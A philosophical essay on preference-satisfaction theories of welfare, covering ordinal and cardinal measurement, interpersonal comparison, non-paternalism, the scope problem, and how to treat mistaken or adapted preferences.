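# Preference-satisfaction theories of welfare and stated preferences as a measure of wellbeing

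## Preferences, welfare and the scales on which welfare can be measured

Welfare, or wellbeing, is what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. It is usually contrasted with wealth. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that money is worth having for what it leads to, while welfare is what ultimately makes a life go well. Being good is also different from being good for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of a Vermeer painting, which has a kind of goodness, though its serenity is not good for the painting itself. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good whether or not it benefits the giver.

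Preference-satisfaction theories, one family of theories of welfare, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that what the person prefers happens. Economists have worked with some version of this idea for most of a century. A few have tried to turn it into an index based on people's answers to survey questions, which would show whether someone's life has improved, by how much, and perhaps how it compares with someone else's. Whether they can succeed depends partly on the theory and partly on what numbers can represent.

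### Where welfare might lie

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare depends on mental states, and that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Other mental-state theorists replace pleasure with satisfaction with one's life. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, can benefit a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. Preference-satisfaction theorists, whom philosophers more often call desire theorists, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that the world turns out as she wants. Part of the appeal of this view is that what is good for her does not depend on anyone else's values.

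Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how far preference-satisfaction theories are from hedonism. The machine gives its user whatever experiences she likes for the rest of her life, without her knowing that she is on it. A user who has always wanted to write a great novel has every sensation of writing one. A preference theorist can easily say what is missing, because she wanted to write a novel and has not written one, but a hedonist has trouble doing so. The case is not decisive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes how quickly philosophers dismiss hedonism because of it. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so a distaste for the machine is the sort of attitude that makes life pleasant.

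Theorists of welfare can agree about what a good life contains and still disagree about why it is good. A hedonist and a preference theorist might both think that a pleasant evening with friends was good for someone, the hedonist because it was pleasant and the preference theorist because the person wanted it.

A preference is a person's ranking of one state of affairs above another, all things considered. A driver may like the taste of whisky better than the taste of water and still prefer to drink the water. A preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs comes about, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Suppose Amina hopes that a refugee family she once helped will find a safe home, and they do, but she never hears of it. She feels no satisfaction, yet on a preference-satisfaction theory her life has gone a little better. If the family had drowned and she had received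 a false report that they were safe, she would have felt satisfied even though her preference was not. Some philosophers take cases like this as a reason to reject the theory, and others accept the result.

One can use preferences to measure welfare without accepting a preference-satisfaction theory. A hedonist, for example, might treat preferences as evidence of welfare because people mostly prefer what they will enjoy. A preference-satisfaction theorist makes the stronger claim that welfare consists in preference satisfaction. On that view, a measure of one person's welfare built on somebody else's preferences measures the wrong thing.

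### Watching people choose and asking them

Economists traditionally infer preferences from purchases. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Individual well-being and social welfare*, sets out the reasoning. Suppose a shopper spends all of her £20 on one basket of goods when she could have bought another for £16. If any basket can be improved in her eyes by some small change (economists call this local non-satiation), then she could also have afforded a basket close to the £16 one that she likes more than the £16 one. She passed over that basket too, so she prefers what she bought. Economists call a preference inferred from an actual choice a revealed preference. If the other basket had cost £25, we could not infer that she liked it less, since she may have wanted it but lacked the money.

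Inferring welfare from purchases has a narrow reach. Fleurbaey observes that most of the theory extending the argument from a single shopper to a society's total consumption shows only whether welfare rose or fell, not by how much. Purchases also don't reveal preferences about things that aren't sold, such as a fairer country or a happier family. To learn about these, researchers have to ask people, usually by posing a hypothetical choice, such as whether they would rather have slightly better health or a slightly happier family. The answer is a stated preference. Stated preferences cover far more of life than purchases do, but they rest on what people say they would choose.

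### Utility as a record of a ranking

A person might prefer living on the coast to living in a town, and living in a town to living in a suburb. Assigning 3 to the coast, 2 to the town and 1 to the suburb gives her a utility function, a rule that assigns each alternative a number so that the preferred alternative always has the higher one. In symbols, u(x) > u(y) exactly when she prefers x to y. The numbers need not measure a quantity of anything within her, but her preferences must be consistent. If she also preferred the suburb to the coast, her ranking would be circular, and no set of numbers could represent it.

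Many other numbers would record the same ranking.

| | Suburb | Town | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Another relabelling in the same order | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Doubled, plus 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 |

An ordinal measure gives only the order of situations, so on an ordinal reading all four rows contain the same information. In the original numbers, moving from town to coast is as big an improvement as moving from suburb to town, since each step is 1. This is no longer true after squaring, when the steps are 3 and 5, or in the next row, where they are 1 and 98. Because the truth of the comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, it is not a fact about the person.

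A cardinal measure allows the sizes of differences to be compared, so its numbers can be changed in far fewer ways than those of a ranking. One may multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant, as in the bottom row, where both steps are 2 and so remain equal. Squaring the numbers would lose the information about how the differences compare. Temperature scales are cardinal in this sense. For example, 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, and the two intervals are equal on both scales. (It is still wrong to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, because that ratio depends on where the zero is.) A ranking of three homes is not enough to justify a cardinal scale. Choices between gambles can provide more information, but whether this gives a scale of welfare is a separate dispute.

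### How economists moved from satisfaction to rankings

*Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* traces the meaning of "utility" in economics from the usefulness of a thing to the satisfaction it gives, both of which come in amounts. In the 1930s, as indifference maps spread, economists came to use the word only for a person's ranking of combinations of goods. An indifference map is a diagram whose curves join the combinations between which a person has no preference, and drawing one requires only that ranking.

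*The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens with a quotation from William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century pioneer of utility theory, who already saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. He reasoned that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling.

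Lionel Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that a popular argument for redistribution relies on comparing different people's utility. According to that argument, people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving pounds from the rich to the poor raises total utility, provided that production does not suffer. Robbins accepted that each person's marginal utility of money diminishes. But diminishing marginal utility concerns the order in which one person ranks the uses of money, and it doesn't show how much a pound is worth to one person compared with another.

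Robbins compared two disagreements. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, because A and B may each claim to get more. Examining their blood, Robbins wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". He then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who is sure that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. His hosts might be indignant, but they could not prove him wrong.

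Robbins thought that comparisons of different people's satisfaction rest on a convention, such as the assumption in public finance that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction, and that economists should not present this convention as a finding. His conclusion is often misremembered as a ban on such comparisons. According to an article on Mises Wire, he expected them to continue, with the value judgement stated openly. Colander goes further in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, arguing that Robbins believed the applied branch, political economy, must include value judgements, and that the profession lost that half of the message. The second edition, published in 1935, is also milder. The first edition says that introspection does not let A "discover" what is going on in B's mind. The second changes the verb to "measure", which makes the claim much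 more plausible, but keeps the statement that there is no way of comparing different people's satisfactions.

Robbins's argument, if it works, counts against comparisons between people, but it still allows a scale that measures the size of one person's own gains. Economists gave up that scale too, largely because they found they could explain exchange without it. The line about blood concerns feelings, which a preference theorist is not trying to compare. Jevons's thousandfold multiplier is a harder problem for preference theories. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by a thousand leaves every preference unchanged, so neither asking what she would choose nor observing what she does choose will show whether the multiplier is there.

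Happiness surveys reopened the question of measuring welfare, this time in terms of mental states. Researchers ask people how happy they are, or how satisfied with their lives, and many economists now use the answers, known as subjective wellbeing, as data about welfare. Ng (1997) urged economists to reassess their position, arguing that people want money only as a means to happiness and that economics had cut itself off from studying happiness by avoiding cardinal utility and comparisons between people. Happiness questions are easy to ask, but Robbins's objection was that asking A and B would not settle who had more satisfaction. To compare their answers on a scale from 0 to 10, a researcher has to assume that two people who both say 7 are about equally happy. To add up changes, the researcher also has to assume that a step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as a step from 7 to 8. These assumptions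 may be sensible, but they would not satisfy a preference theorist, because even a perfect happiness scale would miss what happened to Amina's refugees.

### Comparing levels and comparing gains

A policymaker might want to compare people's levels of welfare, to find out whether Erik is worse off than Sophie, or units of welfare, to find out whether Erik's gain is bigger than Sophie's loss. A scale can support either comparison without the other.

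In an example from the literature on preference-based indices, Erik has a welfare score of 6 and Sophie has 8. Policy A would raise Erik's score by 1, to 7, and lower Sophie's by 0.5, to 7.5. Taken at face value, these figures favour A on every count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry, following the economist Amartya Sen, gives a way to check which conclusions the figures support. Each assumption about how welfare is measured permits a set of relabellings of the scores that leave the information unchanged, and a conclusion is meaningful only if it holds under all of them. The table applies one permitted relabelling for each assumption to Erik's and Sophie's scores.

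| Assumption | Relabelling of the original figures | Erik | Sophie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal; levels and units comparable | Both times 10, plus 5 | 65 → 75 | 85 → 80 |
| Cardinal; only units comparable | Sophie minus 5 | 6 → 7 | 3 → 2.5 |
| Ordinal; levels comparable | One order-preserving relabelling for both | 6 → 6.1 | 8 → 7 |
| Cardinal; nothing comparable | Sophie times 10 | 6 → 7 | 80 → 75 |
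| Ordinal; nothing comparable | A separate order-preserving relabelling for each | 1 → 2 | 500 → 3 |

With full comparability, we can say all of this: Erik is worse off than Sophie, his gain is twice her loss, total welfare rises, and the gap between them shrinks to a quarter of its original size.

If units of welfare can be compared between people but levels cannot, Erik's gain is still twice Sophie's loss, so a utilitarian, who ranks policies by the sum of welfare, can approve A. But the policymaker cannot tell whether A makes their welfare more equal. In the relabelled figures, which are as valid as the originals, Sophie is worse off than Erik, and A widens the gap from 3 to 4.5.

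The position is reversed when the figures are ordinal but levels can be compared between people. Erik is worse off than Sophie however the levels are relabelled, as long as their order is kept, and A raises the lowest level. That is enough to apply the maximin rule, which judges a policy by how the worst-off person fares. In this case Erik and Sophie must also end up closer together, because both of their new levels lie between the two old ones. But the total is no longer meaningful. In the table Erik gains 0.1 and Sophie loses 1, and the original figures are no more authoritative than these.

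When each person has a private cardinal scale, the sizes of Erik's own changes can be compared, so a rival policy that raised him by 2 would do him twice as much good as A. But his changes cannot be compared with Sophie's. Her loss is half of his gain in the original figures and five times his gain in the table. When deciding on A, the policymaker is therefore no better off than with rankings alone, which show only that A is good for Erik and bad for Sophie. The Pareto principle does not help either, because it favours changes that everyone prefers and Sophie does not prefer A.

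Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options and only ordinal rankings that can't be compared between people, no method of ranking options for a society satisfies a short list of mild-looking conditions. The method must produce a consistent ordering from any combination of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and give no one person the power to dictate the result. Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if each person's welfare is measured on a separate cardinal scale, so cardinal measurement without comparability helps very little with social decisions. The impossibility disappears if welfare levels can be compared between people, because maximin then satisfies the conditions, or if units of welfare can be compared, because the utilitarian sum then does.

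Some rules require more than full comparability of levels and units. Prioritarians give extra weight to gains for the worse off, for instance by adding up the square roots of people's welfare. Suppose Erik's welfare is 6 and Sophie's is 8, and policy B would raise Erik's by 0.4 and lower Sophie's by 0.5. The sum of square roots would fall from 5.278 to 5.268, so a prioritarian using this rule would reject B. Subtracting 5 from everyone's welfare changes no comparison of levels or units, but the sum would then rise from 2.732 to 2.764, and the same prioritarian would approve B. The rule works only if the zero of the scale represents something specific, such as a life neither good nor bad for the person living it.

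A policymaker who has only each person's ranking is in the bottom row of the table, and needs more information or another assumption to move up. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, want a measure that supports comparisons of both levels and differences, within one life and between lives. They concede that they are in a minority, because in most of the vast literature on individual utility functions, economists either doubt that welfare can be compared between people or do not discuss it.

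## The view that a person's own preferences settle what is good for them

On a preference-satisfaction theory, what is good for a person depends on what that person prefers, so a measure of welfare has to track different things for different people. Hedonists and objective list theorists can say in advance what is good for everyone, but a preference-satisfaction theorist has to find out what each person prefers. If two people prefer entirely different things, there need not be anything that is good for both of them.

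Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, states the theory as a comparison: satisfying a preference makes someone better off than she would be in an otherwise identical situation without that satisfaction. It does not matter what the preference is for, or whether anyone else sees the point of it. (Whether to count the preferences people actually have, or ones corrected for mistakes, is a separate dispute.)

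Philosophers in this tradition usually speak of desires and give each one a strength, so that satisfying a strong desire does more good than satisfying a weak one. Economists tend to infer these strengths from choices between gambles, while philosophers tend to treat them as basic psychological facts (Barrett 2025, *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*). Almost everyone agrees to leave out desires for things wanted only as a means to something else. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good when it falls.

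The theory can also explain why some things seem good for everyone. Virtually everyone wants friends and some understanding of the world, so virtually everyone benefits from them. Preference theories and objective theories have different implications only for a person who has no interest in these things at all. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that such a person gains nothing from them as that she benefits anyway.

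### Non-paternalism and resonance

One argument for the theory is non-paternalism, the principle that we should judge a person's welfare by her own standards, not those of experts, officials or the majority. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that when we decide what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

Opposition to meddling is compatible with every theory of welfare. An objective list theorist can think that learning Greek would be good for Ann, who has no interest in it, and still think that nobody should make her learn it or even nag her about it. To support a preference-satisfaction theory, non-paternalism has to mean that the list theorist is wrong about Ann's good even if he keeps his opinion to himself. But then the principle is very close to the theory, and it will mostly persuade people who were already inclined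 to accept the theory.

The argument from resonance holds that nothing is good for someone in itself unless it connects with what he would find at least somewhat attractive. Railton (1986) made this argument in *Facts and Values*, where he was writing about non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people argue about which lives are good to lead. Any other view, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo observes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that philosophers of welfare cite this passage constantly, and gives the example of a woman who finds her job tedious and meaningless, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be strange to say that her job, family and religion are good for her.

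Wanting something is an obvious way of finding it attractive, so Heathwood takes resonance to give the theory at least indirect support. It can't give more than that, because resonance is only a necessary condition for something to be good for a person. It rules out goods that she doesn't find at all attractive, but it does not imply that everything she wants is good for her. The view that welcome friendships are the only good would also satisfy it. Railton himself qualified the condition with "at least if he were rational and aware". *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) sets out and criticises his account, on which something is good for a person if a fully informed and fully rational version of him would want him to desire it. So the philosopher most associated with the resonance argument did not think that people's actual preferences settle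 what is good for them.

Both arguments put the person at the centre, but they are distinct, because a good can engage someone and still be imposed on them. Suppose a council closes a football pitch and spends the money on a choir, because the councillors consider music the higher good. Tom joins the choir and comes to love it, so it resonates with him, though he would still rather have the pitch. If the council uses a wellbeing index that gives music more weight than sport, and so scores Tom as better off, it is judging his life by the councillors' standards rather than his own.

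Conversely, a person can freely choose a goal that does not attract her. Suppose a solicitor decides, under no pressure, to become a partner in her firm. She ranks this above her alternatives and gives up her weekends for it, but the prospect does not move her, and neither does the promotion when it comes. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes merely behavioural desire, which is a disposition to try to get something, from genuine attraction to it. The solicitor wants the partnership only in the behavioural sense. A non-paternalist has a reason to count the promotion as good for her, since she set the goal herself, while someone persuaded by resonance has a reason not to. This is awkward for anyone who measures welfare through choices, because the solicitor could make exactly the same choices as a colleague who longs to be a partner.

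### What the theory requires of a measure

A measure faithful to the theory has to meet two requirements. Individualism requires that a person's welfare be measured by that person's own preferences, not by an average or an expert's opinion. Unrestrictedness requires that no preference be excluded because of its object. A researcher may still exclude preferences on formal grounds, for instance because they change from day to day or are merely instrumental, since this does not require judging what is worth wanting.

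Both requirements follow from non-paternalism. Weighting Nadia's health by her neighbours' preferences, or deleting one of her preferences because it looks silly, judges her life by other people's standards. Resonance gives the requirements less support. It rules out counting things Nadia does not care about as good for her, but it does not determine how much weight each of the remaining things should have. It hardly supports unrestrictedness at all, because a measure that omits something she cares about misses part of her good without crediting her with anything she does not care about.

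The difference from other theories is easy to see in symbols. Write a person's welfare as

W_i = f_i(w_i)

where w_i is the list of things that matter for the welfare of person i, and f_i is the rule that turns the state of those things into a level of welfare.

| Theory | What is on the list | How the items combine |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and pain, for everyone | By the same rule for everyone |
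| Objective list theory | Several goods, the same for everyone | By the same rule for everyone |
| Preference-satisfaction theory | Whatever person i has preferences about | As person i's own preferences combine them |

One can also write the preference-satisfaction theory with the same rule and the same one-item list for everyone, the item being how far the person's preferences are satisfied. To fill in that item, a researcher would still need to know the person's own list and rule.

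Suppose Nadia cares about her health and her choir, and her welfare is 3 × health + choir. Owen cares about his health and his football club, and his welfare is health + 2 × club. If Owen's health improves by one step and his club's fortunes fall by one, his welfare changes by 1 − 2 = −1. A researcher who uses Nadia's formula for Owen breaks individualism, and Owen appears to gain 3. Using Owen's own weights but leaving out football breaks unrestrictedness, and he appears to gain 1.

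The rule does not have to be a weighted sum. Someone who can enjoy music only when she is well might have a rule that multiplies health by music, so extra concerts would be worth nothing to her while she was very ill. Meeting both requirements in a survey would mean finding out each person's list and rule, which is expensive.

### The grass-counter and the football fan

John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only aim in life is to count the blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. On a preference-satisfaction theory, his life goes well if he counts them, perhaps better than the life of a frustrated novelist, and many people find this absurd.

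Some theorists hope that a man who vividly understood his alternatives would lose interest in counting grass. Heathwood does not see why information must have this effect. He suspects that people who expect it to are tacitly assuming that good information rids us of desires for things not worth having, which presupposes the independent standard of value that the theory is meant to do without. One can also doubt the intuition that the grass-counter's life is going badly. Barrett mentions the reply that our judgements about the welfare of people with very unusual psychologies are unreliable, and this reply has some force. It is hard to picture the grass-counter without imagining that he is lonely, or driven by a compulsion he would like to be rid of. A preference theorist could agree that such a man's life was going badly, because other preferences of his would be unsatisfied, but Rawls's man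 simply likes counting grass.

The remaining option Heathwood presents is to accept the result. One can still say that the man is wasting his talents, or that his life lacks beauty, without saying that it is bad for him. This seems the right reply for anyone who takes non-paternalism seriously, and it makes no exception to unrestrictedness. An analyst who excluded grass-counting from an index as pointless would need a test for pointlessness, and that test would probably have to use the analyst's own standards.

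Preferences about what other people do raise a different difficulty. A devoted football fan might, without seeming very strange, care more about his club's promotion than about a modest improvement in his own health. Lists of human goods do not usually include a football club's success, so a measure built from such a list misses something that matters a great deal to him. An unrestricted preference theory must count the promotion, but it then implies that his life improves as soon as the club goes up, even if he is at sea without a radio and has not heard the news.

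### Preferences about other people

In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, a traveller meets a sick stranger on a train and comes to want her to recover. She does recover, but they never meet again and he never hears of it. Does her recovery make him better off? The case resembles Amina's hope for the refugees, except that Amina had helped them, while the traveller had only talked with the stranger.

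Philosophers call this the scope problem, because people want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. It differs from the grass-counter problem because a stranger's recovery is worth wanting. Requiring that the person know about the outcome does not solve it. As Barrett points out, even if the traveller keeps his wish for years and then learns of the recovery, the recovery itself still doesn't seem to have made him better off.

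One reply is to restrict the theory to preferences about one's own life. In 1980 Mark Overvold proposed counting only preferences for things that logically could not occur unless the person existed at the time. This excludes the traveller's wish, because the stranger can recover without him. But it also excludes the fan's hope for his club and a mother's hope that her children will flourish after she has died. It still counts a man's wish to do his duty, even when doing it ruins him, because he cannot do his duty without existing. The proposal also violates unrestrictedness outright, because it sorts preferences by what they are for.

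Barrett's better proposal is to count only what people want for their own sake. He imagines a woman who is up for a prestigious award and accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. The father, the award and the strength of his desire could be the same in either case, so Barrett adds a fourth element, the target, to the usual account of desire, so that agent A desires outcome x with strength s for the sake of t. An outcome benefits someone only if he is the target of his own desire for it. The traveller wants the recovery for the stranger's sake, so it does not benefit him. Parents often want their children to do well partly for the parents' own sake, which explains why a child's success can benefit a parent.

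This would look circular if wanting something for someone's sake just meant wanting it because it would be good for them, but Barrett denies that it does. A parent can want a debauched but contented son to become virtuous, for the son's own sake, while admitting that it would lower his welfare. A more awkward case is the traveller who wants, for his own sake, the stranger to recover. Barrett replies that if the traveller felt a deep kinship with her, it is not odd that her recovery would benefit him, and that if he felt no such kinship, his wish is bizarre and belongs in the same category as the wish to count grass.

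The proposal leaves the theory largely unrestricted, since preferences about any subject can count, and the same outcome can count for one person and not for another. But applying it requires finding out for whose sake each person wants each thing. If a woman says she would give up some of her own health to improve her sister's, her ranking does not show how much of the improvement she wants for her own sake.

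Few philosophers accept that the traveller is better off, although this view is simpler because no preferences have to be excluded and researchers can use people's rankings as they are. It causes a problem when someone adds up welfare across people. If a hundred people want the stranger to recover, her recovery counts as a benefit to her and to each of them, so treating her comes out as much more worthwhile than treating a patient nobody has met.

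Overvold saw that self-sacrifice makes the difficulty sharper. Suppose a woman gives most of her savings to charity because, all things considered, that is what she prefers. If her welfare consists in the satisfaction of her all-things-considered preferences, the gift was the best thing for her and she sacrificed nothing. Nobody who got what they preferred on balance could ever have sacrificed anything. A theorist can accept this too, but must then tell the woman she is wrong to think she gave something up. On Barrett's view, she wanted the money to go to charity for other people's sake, so the gift frustrated what she wanted for her own sake and was a real sacrifice. (If she also wanted, for her own sake, to be a generous person, she got something in return.) This is a strong reason to adopt some such restriction. But with that restriction, the all-things-considered ranking that people report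 when researchers ask them to choose is not yet the ranking that determines their welfare.

### Malicious preferences

If a man wants a former colleague's business to fail and it does, the theory implies that this is good for him. Restricting the theory to what he wants for his own sake doesn't avoid this result, because he may well want the failure for his own sake. Restricting it to the preferences he would have with full information may not avoid it either, because learning about the colleague's misery might only please him more.

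Heathwood replies that we can condemn such preferences morally without denying that people benefit from satisfying them. This seems right, since a successful act of spite is galling partly because the spiteful person has benefited from it.

Someone who accepts this reply can still object to a government promoting welfare by satisfying racist preferences. A government can decline to act on a preference without denying that satisfying it would benefit the person who holds it. Each person's welfare is still measured by all of their preferences, including those the government won't act on. An official who removes a person's racist preferences from the index, and still calls the result a measure of that person's welfare, has given up the unrestricted view.

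### Preferring to be badly off

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, discusses someone who feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself by taking a hard, boring job. He gets what he wants and is miserable. A preference theorist can say that satisfying his desire for the job was good in itself, but that the job is bad for him overall because it frustrates many of his other desires day after day.

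A paradox arises when someone wants low welfare for its own sake. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, uses a simple version of the theory, on which a person's welfare at a moment is the total strength of his satisfied desires minus the total strength of his frustrated ones. Suppose his ordinary desires, for a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, contribute −6 to his welfare, and he also has a desire of strength 10 that his welfare be negative. If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

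One response is to deny that anyone can have such a desire. On some accounts, to desire something is to divide the ways the world could be into wanted and unwanted ones, and here no consistent division exists. On this view, the self-loathing man must want something else, perhaps that none of his ordinary desires come true. Skow finds this strained. He asks us to suppose that A's only desire is that B be well off, and B's only desire is that A be badly off. The same contradiction follows, but it is very hard to believe that two people could not have these desires.

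His own solution is to let satisfaction come in degrees, from 1 for complete satisfaction down to −1 for complete frustration. Suppose for simplicity that welfare can range from −40 to 40, and that the desire to be badly off becomes steadily less satisfied as welfare W rises, so that its degree of satisfaction is −W/40. Then

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/40)

which gives W = −4.8. The desire is satisfied to degree 0.12, adding 1.2 to the −6 from the beer, peanuts and weather, and the contradiction has gone. The straight line and the limits of 40 are only for convenience. A consistent answer exists as long as the degree of satisfaction changes continuously with welfare.

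This leaves the theory almost unrestricted. It still cannot allow a desire that is completely satisfied by any negative welfare, however slight, and not at all otherwise. Skow doubts that anyone could tell by reflection that they had such a desire. The restriction to what people want for their own sake would also resolve some cases. A penitent who wants to suffer because justice demands it may not want this for her own sake. If not, her wish does not affect her welfare, which stays at −6, and she gets what she wants without paradox.

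### Is resonance a sound constraint?

Defenders of the theory appeal to resonance when faced with cases like these, so it matters whether resonance is true. Heathwood suspects that it simply seems right to many people. He says it is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things that will never interest her. Connie Rosati has argued for a version on which something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it.

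Dorsey (2017), in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, complains that philosophers have given very little reason to believe the constraint, although virtually everyone finds it plausible. He defends it with a new argument, based on the special relationship between people and the things they value. If he is right about the earlier defences, one of the main supports of preference-satisfaction theories was for a long time little more than a widely shared intuition.

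Fanciullo objects to Dorsey's version of the constraint, on which something is good for a person only if she has the right sort of valuing attitude towards it. Babies, cats and dogs probably can't value anything in this way, but surely health is good for a baby. He also imagines someone who spends her life enjoying food, dancing and books but never values the enjoyment. He argues that Dorsey's version implies her life is no better than one spent staring at a wall without emotion. He would require only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the good. This requirement still explains what is wrong with praising the tedious job and the manipulative family, but hedonists and objective list theorists can accept it as readily as preference theorists can.

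Preferences that change over time raise another problem. Suppose a teenager loves computer games, hates studying and doesn't want a career, but his parents correctly predict that he will want one later. Studying would satisfy more of his preferences over his whole life, so a theorist who counts future preferences must say that it is better for him, even though it doesn't appeal to him now. If resonance requires that a good appeal to him when he chooses, the preference-satisfaction theory violates it. If the good only has to appeal to him when he receives it, the theory meets the requirement, but hedonism arguably does too, since a pleasant feeling is attractive at least while it lasts.

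Guy Fletcher argued in 2013 that even an objective list can meet the resonance constraint, provided that every good on it involves the person's own attitudes. Friendship qualifies because nobody can have a friend without caring about her, and Fletcher thinks virtue does too. Railton asked only for "a connection", and a list like Fletcher's does exclude goods that leave a person completely unmoved. One might still object that caring about a friend is not the same as wanting friendship, and that Railton had a closer connection in mind. Someone persuaded by Fletcher could accept resonance and still measure everybody with one list and one set of weights, which non-paternalism forbids.

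## What to do when preferences rest on mistakes

Suppose Leila chooses a glass of lemonade over a glass of water, not knowing that the lemonade is poisoned. She gets the drink she preferred, and it kills her. If a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers, the lemonade was apparently better for Leila than the water, which is absurd.

Preference theorists can reply that Leila preferred to enjoy a sweet drink and carry on with her day, which never happened. She would have ranked being poisoned far below drinking water. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing the person's beliefs, since people sometimes choose one thing while preferring another that they wrongly think is unavailable. On this view, Leila's case is a problem for inferring welfare from choices or survey answers,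 but not for the theory itself. But the reply works only because Leila has a settled preference about being poisoned that we can consult once we correct her belief, and sometimes people have no such preference.

### Inconsistent, framed and adapted preferences

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes someone choosing between three flats at the same rent.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
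|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she prefers whichever flat is better in more respects, she prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. Each of these judgements is sensible by itself, but together they form a circle, so they don't determine which flat would be best for her. She has no false beliefs about the flats that we could correct.

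The wording of a question can also change what people prefer. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the first. Another group read that under the first programme 400 people would die, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. These were choices about other people's lives, and no respondent saw both versions, but the gap is so large that many would presumably have answered differently in the other group.

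Adaptive preferences are ones that people form because their options are limited. The title of Jon Elster's 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, refers to the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Rekha grew up in a village where girls rarely go to secondary school, and she sincerely says she would rather not have gone. She may know what schools are like, and she may give the same answer however we word the question. Many people still hesitate to conclude that staying at home was best for her. Yet adapting is not always bad. Someone who loses his sight and comes to care more about music has also adapted, and it would be odd to discount his love of music for that reason.

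A policy can change the preferences we would use to judge it. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) gives the example of Ljubljana, where people protested when the city announced plans for a car-free centre but largely approved of it once it existed. They may have wrongly expected the shops to close. But they may also just prefer whatever arrangement they currently have, in which case neither their earlier nor their later preferences are obviously the right ones to use.

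### Correcting the preferences

The most popular response among preference theorists is that only corrected preferences count. Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the theory by how much they correct. Actual preferences are the ones people have. Informed preferences are the ones they are able to form on accurate information and reasonable reflection. Ideal preferences are the ones they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. To have an informed preference between the drinks, Leila has to know about the poison. To have an ideal preference, she would need to know everything relevant to the choice and reason about it without error, which no real person can do. The informed version also allows for some ignorance and inconsistency, and how much can depend on the person and the choice.

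The more knowledge and intelligence we add, the less the idealised person resembles the actual one. Tyler Cowen wrote in 1993 that "a self with radically different brain endowments and capacities" could not judge his welfare, because it would be somebody else. David Sobel doubted that one self could have all the relevant knowledge, since knowing some lives at first hand changes what it is like to live others. For example, someone who has lived in several capitals can no longer find out how life feels to a contented villager who has never thought of leaving. Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed version of a person might differ from her so much that she would have no reason to accept its judgement. If so, the theory of ideal preferences has trouble with resonance, because the actual person might not care about what her idealised self wants.

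Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, points out that if she knew everything in every library, she might have no further desire to read, but that wouldn't show whether reading is good for her now. Railton's version of the theory avoids this problem, because an omniscient Thoma could still want the ignorant one to read. But it doesn't explain why the actual Thoma should care what her omniscient self wants for her.

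A theorist must also decide what complete information includes. Ben McQuillin and the economist Robert Sugden called the ideas of complete information and unlimited cognition "inescapably normative". For example, a smoker might watch a film of lung surgery and stop wanting to smoke. A theorist might say that the film informed the smoker, or that it frightened him out of a preference he had formed in full knowledge of the risks. Medical facts alone don't settle which description is right, and a theorist who thinks smoking is bad for people will find it easy to choose the first.

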